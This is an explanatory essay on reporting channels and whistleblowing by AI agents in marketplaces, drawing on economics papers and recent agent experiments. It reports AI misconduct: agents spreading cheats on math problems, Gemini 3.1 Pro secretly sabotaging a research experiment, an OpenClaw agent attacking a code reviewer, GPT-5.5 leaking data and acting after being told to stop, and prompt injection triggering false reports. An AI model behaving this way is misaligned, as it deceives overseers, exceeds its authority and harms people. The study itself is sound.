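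George Ingebretsen of AI Village, a project that studies groups of agents, said that five or six out of "thousands" of agents had considered speaking up, according to Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen*. "Thousands" overstates the number of agents examined, but correcting it hardly changes the finding. The search may have missed some cases, but even if it missed nine out of ten, only about one agent in 20 would have considered speaking up.

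The few agents that considered reporting gave ordinary reasons for keeping quiet. One saw exposed credentials and decided that reporting them wasn't its task. Others thought they had no way to reach a person, and METR found that they didn't look for a way. Some treated the message board the agents used to coordinate as a reasonable authority and raised the problem there, so their complaints went to the same group they were complaining about.

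Some agents do report cheating. Cadena 3 describes a Google DeepMind experiment, published in September 2026, in which 100 agents worked on hard mathematical problems. One of them found a loophole, cheating spread, and the group "solved" 34 problems in 27 minutes. But about a quarter of the agents opposed the cheats. They audited the fake proofs, warned others, organised a boycott and complained to the organisers, eventually outnumbering the cheats 24 to 14. When their complaints got no attention, they used a tool meant for software bugs to reach people. They may have acted differently from the agents in the Hugging Face case partly because they had organisers and a bug tool to turn to, though the tasks were also very different.

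### How sure a reporter needs to be

Even with a channel available, a penalty for mistakes can keep an honest agent quiet. Suppose a reporter believes with confidence q that its report is right. It gains b if the report is right and loses f if it is wrong. Filing is worthwhile when

q × b > (1 − q) × f, or q > f / (b + f)

With a benefit of 1, the penalty determines how sure the reporter must be.

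| Penalty for a wrong report | Confidence needed to file |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The platform would usually prefer a much lower threshold. If a violation does 100 units of harm that a check would prevent, and the check uses resources worth 5 units, the platform benefits from any report with more than a 5% chance of being right. If the verifier catches 98% of violations and wrongly sanctions 2% of innocent agents, and each wrongful sanction does 50 units of harm, the threshold rises only to about 6%.

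With a penalty of 9, agents don't report suspicions they consider between 6% and 90% likely to be right, although the platform would want those reports. If 100 agents each hold a separate suspicion that is 60% likely to be right, none of them files a report. Checking all 100 would have cost 500 and uncovered 60 violations that do 6,000 units of harm. The range of useful reports that agents withhold is narrower when checking is expensive. At a cost of 40 per check, the platform wouldn't want reports that are less than about 40% likely to be right.

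This is the main argument for penalising lies and baseless claims rather than errors. Suppose the platform imposes the penalty of 9 only when it finds bad faith, and wrongly finds it in 5% of honest mistakes. An honest reporter's expected loss from a mistake is then 0.45, so it needs to be only 31% sure to justify reporting. If that error rate is 1%, the threshold falls to 8%. If the platform detects a liar's bad faith half the time, the liar still expects to lose 4.5 on each rejected report.

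The same arithmetic limits how harsh the penalty for bad faith can be. If the platform raises it to 90 and still misjudges 5% of honest mistakes, honest reporters need to be 82% sure before reporting, almost as sure as when the platform punished every error. A platform that wants severe penalties for bad faith therefore has to misjudge very few honest mistakes.

The benefit b matters as much as the penalty. A hotel gains little from the removal of a dishonest lamp seller, since it can buy lamps elsewhere. If b is zero, any penalty for mistakes makes silence the better choice, and the operator can instruct its agents never to report. The formula also suggests why lower penalties would probably not have helped in the Hugging Face case. The agents that considered reporting lacked a reason to report and an obvious way to do it, and they didn't mention a penalty.

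A platform can give agents a reason to report by rewarding them, which brings its own problems, or by requiring them to report serious violations. If an agent loses 9 for staying silent about a real violation and 9 for a wrong report, the confidence it needs before reporting is worthwhile falls from 90% to 47%. But agents would then report doubtful cases to protect themselves, and the platform would have to reconstruct what each agent had seen to enforce the duty.

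It is simpler for operators to write the threshold into the agent's instructions, an option no employer has with people. Harbour Hotels could tell B-207 to report any offer of money for a review, even if it is only 10% sure that the offer breaks a rule. It is uncertain how closely agents would follow such a number, because language models don't always weigh gains and losses as the formula assumes. The agents in Ng and Shen's simulated market, for instance, rarely filed complaints even though a victim could usually expect to profit from one.

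### What research on human whistleblowers suggests

The accused may also threaten the reporter. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses a game with an authority, a possible wrongdoer and a witness whose claims the authority can't verify. The wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate if the authority intervenes. Acting on every report makes this threat more effective, because each intervention then reveals that the witness has talked.

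Suppose Lumen Lamps threatens to stop supplying Harbour Hotels if the marketplace inspects its account, and believes there is a 20% chance that Harbour will report it. The table shows what Lumen can infer from an inspection under different policies.

| Chance of inspection after a report | Chance of inspection without one | Chance that Harbour reported, given an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
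| 30% | 10% | 43% |
| 60% | 20% | 43% |

Under the policy in the top row, Lumen loses nothing by making the threat as long as Harbour stays quiet, and it never punishes a customer that said nothing. If the marketplace also inspects sellers at random, Lumen must sometimes either drop an innocent customer and lose that customer's orders or fail to carry out the threat. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* concludes that an authority that responds too readily to reports will stop receiving them.

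*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, draws a practical rule from this. The authority should first get witnesses to complain, and then increase enforcement without making its interventions more revealing. The two lower rows of the table illustrate the second step. The marketplace doubles both inspection rates, and Lumen learns no more about Harbour than before.

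This advice applies to deciding which accounts to inspect, where the platform can tolerate some randomness. The platform would be wrong to ignore message 7 after opening it and finding the offer. The theory matters most for conduct that leaves no record, such as a telephone call between two agents.

Harsh punishment of the accused can also make reports less reliable. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models an offender with several potential victims. When the punishment is very harsh, an offender who has already harmed one person has a reason not to harm the others, since each new victim could make another accusation. A real victim should therefore expect the others to have nothing to report. If accusers don't want to report alone, the victim stays quiet, and reports carry less and less information about what happened. One proposed remedy is a lighter punishment.

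In their later paper, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020), Pei and Strulovici find the same problem when witnesses risk retaliation and a court pools accusations to decide whether the accused committed at least one offence, without specifying which. A marketplace that removes a seller once enough agents complain about anything would resemble that court. A single victim has more reason to come forward when the marketplace judges each alleged violation on its own evidence and starts with modest sanctions.

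These are mathematical models of people who reason carefully about each other, and experiments with real people give less tidy results. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested legal protection in a laboratory game where employees could report misconduct and prosecutors could investigate it. Protection led to more reports, as expected. Their theory predicted that it would also improve detection and deterrence, but it did not, and false or less informative reports explained only part of the shortfall.

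*Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), an earlier version of the study, compared two standards of protection. The experiment was prompted by the worry that unproductive employees would invent misconduct so that their employers couldn't dismiss them. "Belief-based" protection, which is easy to obtain, increased both true and false claims. The false ones gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. These effects were milder under a stricter, "fact-based" standard.

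An AI agent has no job to protect, but a marketplace could accidentally give it a similar motive to file a report. If the rules forbid any action against an agent while a report it filed is pending, a seller that expects to be removed will file one. The rules should therefore protect reporters only from the consequences of reporting, and the platform should still be able to sanction them for separate violations it would have punished anyway.

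The result about prosecutors may transfer better, since it depends on reviewers losing confidence in reports. After reading 20 invented complaints, reviewers will probably read the next one less carefully, whoever wrote it. Easy protection for reporters works best if the platform can also reject weak reports with little effort. Fact-based protection would prevent some false claims, but it would also leave many honest but mistaken reporters unprotected, because agents in a market see only fragments of each other's conduct.

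### Safeguards for reporters

The basic safeguard is a promise not to penalize reasonable mistakes. Where the promise appears matters more than its wording. A person may hear about it from colleagues, but an agent acts on the text in its context, and few agents read a platform's terms before each decision. The platform should put the promise in the description of the reporting tool, which the agent reads when deciding whether to use it. The description could read, "You may report a suspicion. A wrong report has no penalty if you describe accurately what you saw and label what you infer."

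A channel with a low threshold, such as one for short tips that can lead only to a check, further reduces the time and computing a report takes. This suits agents that notice something odd in the middle of another task. If B-207 has to spend ten minutes and several dollars' worth of computing on a complaint about a $15 offer, its operator would sensibly prefer that it skip the complaint and continue buying lamps.

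Keeping a reporter's identity confidential takes more than leaving out its name. If the only evidence is a message to Harbour Hotels, Lumen's operator will know who reported it. Before contacting Lumen, the platform can search its other orders for the same wording. If 12 customers received the offer, the platform can cite all 12 messages, and Lumen can't tell which customer complained, or whether any of them did. If only Harbour received the offer, the platform should tell Harbour that Lumen will probably work out who reported it and let Harbour choose whether to go ahead, unless the violation is serious enough to override that choice.

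Timing can also identify a reporter. If an inspection begins 30 seconds after an order, the seller can guess that the buyer made the report. If nothing urgent is at stake, the platform can collect reports and open the week's inspections together, including inspections of some randomly chosen accounts.

Reporters also need protection if the accused does identify them. Anthropic has an anti-retaliation policy for people who suspect that it has broken the safety rules in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, describes the reporting channel in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff can report anonymously through an outside service. Reports go to the officer in charge of the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer.

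The policy covers people, and only this type of breach. AIWI welcomes its publication but says a policy is a statement rather than an action. The group wants companies to track the number of reports, how many are anonymous and how often retaliation follows. It also notes that in 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the victims had reported internally first. That isn't the rate at which internal reporters suffer retaliation, because most people report internally first (75% in the commission's successful cases in 2021) and an employer can hardly punish a report it doesn't know about. The figure does show why a report should not go to the person it accuses.

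The number of reports is a poor measure of whether reporters feel safe, because a month with few reports could mean good behaviour or fear. A marketplace of agents can test this more directly than an employer can. It could send improper but harmless offers to 50 buying agents from accounts it controls, and count how many report them. If 30 of 50 reported the offers before a new penalty and 12 of 50 did afterwards, the penalty has probably deterred honest reporters. The platform would need operators' consent to the tests, and some agents might recognise the offers as fake. Nobody appears to have tried this in a real market.

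### What retaliation against an agent would be

Retaliation by a competitor or supplier is fairly easy to define, because it harms the operator. After B-207's report, Lumen might refuse Harbour's orders, delay them, leave bad reviews or charge Harbour more. Software that sets a price for each customer can raise Harbour's prices in milliseconds, without any hostile message. If Lumen quotes Harbour $46 for a lamp that 30 similar buyers can get for $40 to $42, the platform should ask Lumen for a reason. It could require such explanations for 90 days after a report and treat an unexplained difference as retaliation. A supplier must still be able to demand payment in advance from a customer that doesn't pay its bills.

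Retaliation by an agent's own operator is harder to define. Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh*, an essay for people who run companies' compliance programmes, asks whether it would mean deleting the agent or altering its code. It also asks whether an agent's internal report is really a report or more like an alert from a fraud-detection system. Even if the idea of retaliation doesn't apply to an alert, an operator might still disable an agent that reports often, as people disconnect smoke alarms that keep going off.

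Operators also delete and alter agents as routine maintenance. An operator may replace a model because a better one is available, or clear its memory because the memory contains errors. Treating every change as retaliation would prevent operators from repairing agents. The practical concern for a reporting regime is losing information. The operator should have to preserve the agent's logs, memory and instructions until the case ends, after which it can change what it likes. This rule works whether or not agents have interests that deletion could harm.

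A threat against one agent may have no effect on it, especially if it keeps no memory between sessions. But retaliation can still affect which models operators choose. Operators who lose suppliers after a report can switch to models that report less, and the experiment with a cheating teammate found large differences between models. If models that stay silent cause their operators less trouble, they could become more common in a market even if nobody orders agents to stay silent. This risk is a stronger reason to protect operators than any single act of revenge.

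Restricting an agent's ability to object can be risky too. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) simulated a research project in which the project lead limited an agent's right to post in the discussion after it had objected to an experiment twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one run, it reasoned that open resistance would fail. The researchers had searched for scenarios that provoke such behaviour. They also ran no version in which the agent kept its posting rights, so the restriction may not have been the cause. Ten other models never sabotaged the experiment secretly.

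Agents can also retaliate against people. Lynch and colleagues recount a real case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an OpenClaw agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. A ban on retaliation should therefore cover what an agent does to a human reviewer or reporter, and hold the agent's operator responsible.

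### Two hotlines for AI agents

The silence in the Hugging Face case prompted people to build reporting channels. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported on 16 September that two new hotlines let agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, created the AI Contact Hotline for agents with limited internet access. The AI Agent Hotline serves agents with full internet access and lets them choose whether to make a report public.

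The AI Agent Hotline also provides instructions that developers can copy into their agents' prompts. Agents given these instructions should immediately report credible evidence of unauthorised access, a security breach or misuse of login details, according to Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline*. That scope is reasonably clear but narrow, since it leaves out fake reviews, rudeness and most other conduct that a marketplace would regulate.

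The hotlines require very little proof. Сизов (2026) notes in *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* that the AI Agent Hotline accepts reports from people as well as agents. A sender doesn't need to set up an email account. This helps an agent with little time and few tools, but it also means a competitor could pose as a worried agent, or a web page with hidden instructions could make a real agent send a false alarm.

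Open intake is defensible for a hotline that can only pass on a warning, but it would be dangerous on a platform that removes agents, as the false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations showed. A hotline also can't open a company's records, so the company concerned must do most of the checking. A report can do damage if the agent includes customers' data or working passwords as evidence.

Heute counted three reports from agents in the hotlines' early days, two of them about an incident at Hugging Face. If that incident was the July attack, those two reports came about two months too late to help stop it. Three reports are too few to show whether the hotlines work or how many false alarms they will attract.

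Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor at Cornell, objects to the approach behind them because he worries that training agents to report each other could teach the agents the wrong norms. In remarks relayed by Cadena 3, he warned of an automated surveillance state in which people watch what they say to an AI in case it calls the police. He would rather give agents good examples of collective behaviour to imitate, such as message boards where they work together on science or philosophy.

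The hotlines' creators don't seem to have answered Levine publicly, but the hotlines' design addresses part of his objection. The AI Agent Hotline's instructions concern break-ins and stolen credentials, which are very different from the private remarks he has in mind, and developers decide whether to add those instructions. In the DeepMind experiment, agents repurposed a bug tool to report cheating, so some agents will look for a channel whether or not anyone has built one. A proper hotline at least gives them guidance on what is worth reporting.

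Levine's point about norms is harder to dismiss. In the Hugging Face case, some agents treated a message board full of rule-breakers as an authority. Posters with better habits might have told them to stop, or to tell a person. A platform could use both his proposal and a hotline. But positive examples would do little to stop a seller that cheats because cheating is profitable.

Watching agents can also mean watching people, because every agent acts for someone. A report about Lumen's agent is also a report about Lumen's owner, and anyone who reads B-207's log can see what Harbour Hotels bought. A platform can reduce the intrusion by limiting reports to conduct on the platform that breaks a published rule, and by forbidding agents to search for violations in private material that they don't need for their task.

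### Why developers limit outside reporting by their models

Developers have been cautious about letting models contact the authorities since tests in 2025 showed that some would do so. Radical Compliance describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 worked for a simulated drug company and found signs of fraud in clinical trial data. Its instructions were to act boldly in service of its values. It emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and copied in the Securities and Exchange Commission and the news organisation ProPublica. The model didn't try an internal company hotline first, and the essay suggests that the testers may not have given it one.

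*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its models to think and act. In it, Anthropic accepts that it could in principle be right for Claude to report severe human misconduct to outsiders without permission, once Claude has exhausted the other options. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to treat this as essentially ruled out. It doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no established way of handling such reports.

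The restriction concerns unauthorised reports to outsiders. Claude can raise a concern with the people it works for, decline to take part, or use a reporting channel that someone with the authority has approved. Askell and colleagues also want it to tell those people about rogue behaviour by AI systems, including its own, without being asked. An agent that followed this guidance in the Hugging Face case would have alerted OpenAI.

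The argument about mistakes is stronger for models because they operate at such a large scale. Suppose a model has 100 million conversations a day, and 1 in 100,000 reveals a serious crime. If it recognises 90% of the crimes and wrongly suspects 1 in 10,000 innocent conversations, it will send the authorities 900 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones every day. A marketplace can dismiss a false report by reading one message, but a police investigation can seriously harm an innocent person. If a correct report prevents 100 units of harm and a false one causes 50, the model should be at least 33% sure before it reports, but in this example only about 8% of its suspicions are right.

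A model can also misjudge when to act, even when it understands the facts. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a founder who was closing his company asked GPT-5.5 to send investors a misleading notice about their final payments. In one run the model sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, and passed information from the founder's laptop to the lawyer handling the closure. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors while he was away. In another run it refused to send the notice, which would have protected the investors without disclosing anything.

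Some agents already contact outsiders without any agreed channel. The security expert Bruce Schneier published two such emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* and called them "vaguely coherent". One sender described itself as a Claude agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Schneier suspects that models write to him because their training data presents him as someone to contact about security problems. Recipients of such messages can't easily tell whether an agent wrote them, who runs the agent, or whether the problem exists.

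Radical Compliance points out that regulators would object if a company stopped its human employees from going to them, and raises the question of whether disabling an agent's outside reporting is a kind of retaliation in advance. The comparison is imperfect because an employee has legal rights and answers personally for a false accusation, but the public loses the same information in both cases. One partial remedy is to make sure that an agent's internal reports reach a person who is free to go to a regulator and is legally protected for doing so, for example under the EU Whistleblower Directive.

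A marketplace has to allow for these limits when it designs its own reporting channel. An agent that runs on Claude may treat the marketplace as an outsider and tell only its operator what it saw. The marketplace may then never learn of the violation if the operator prefers to stay on good terms with the accused seller. The marketplace should therefore require every operator, as a condition of registration, to authorise its agents, in their instructions, to report violations to the marketplace. The authorisation should name the channel and the kinds of conduct it covers, so that B-207 knows it may report Lumen's offer to the marketplace but not email the police about it.
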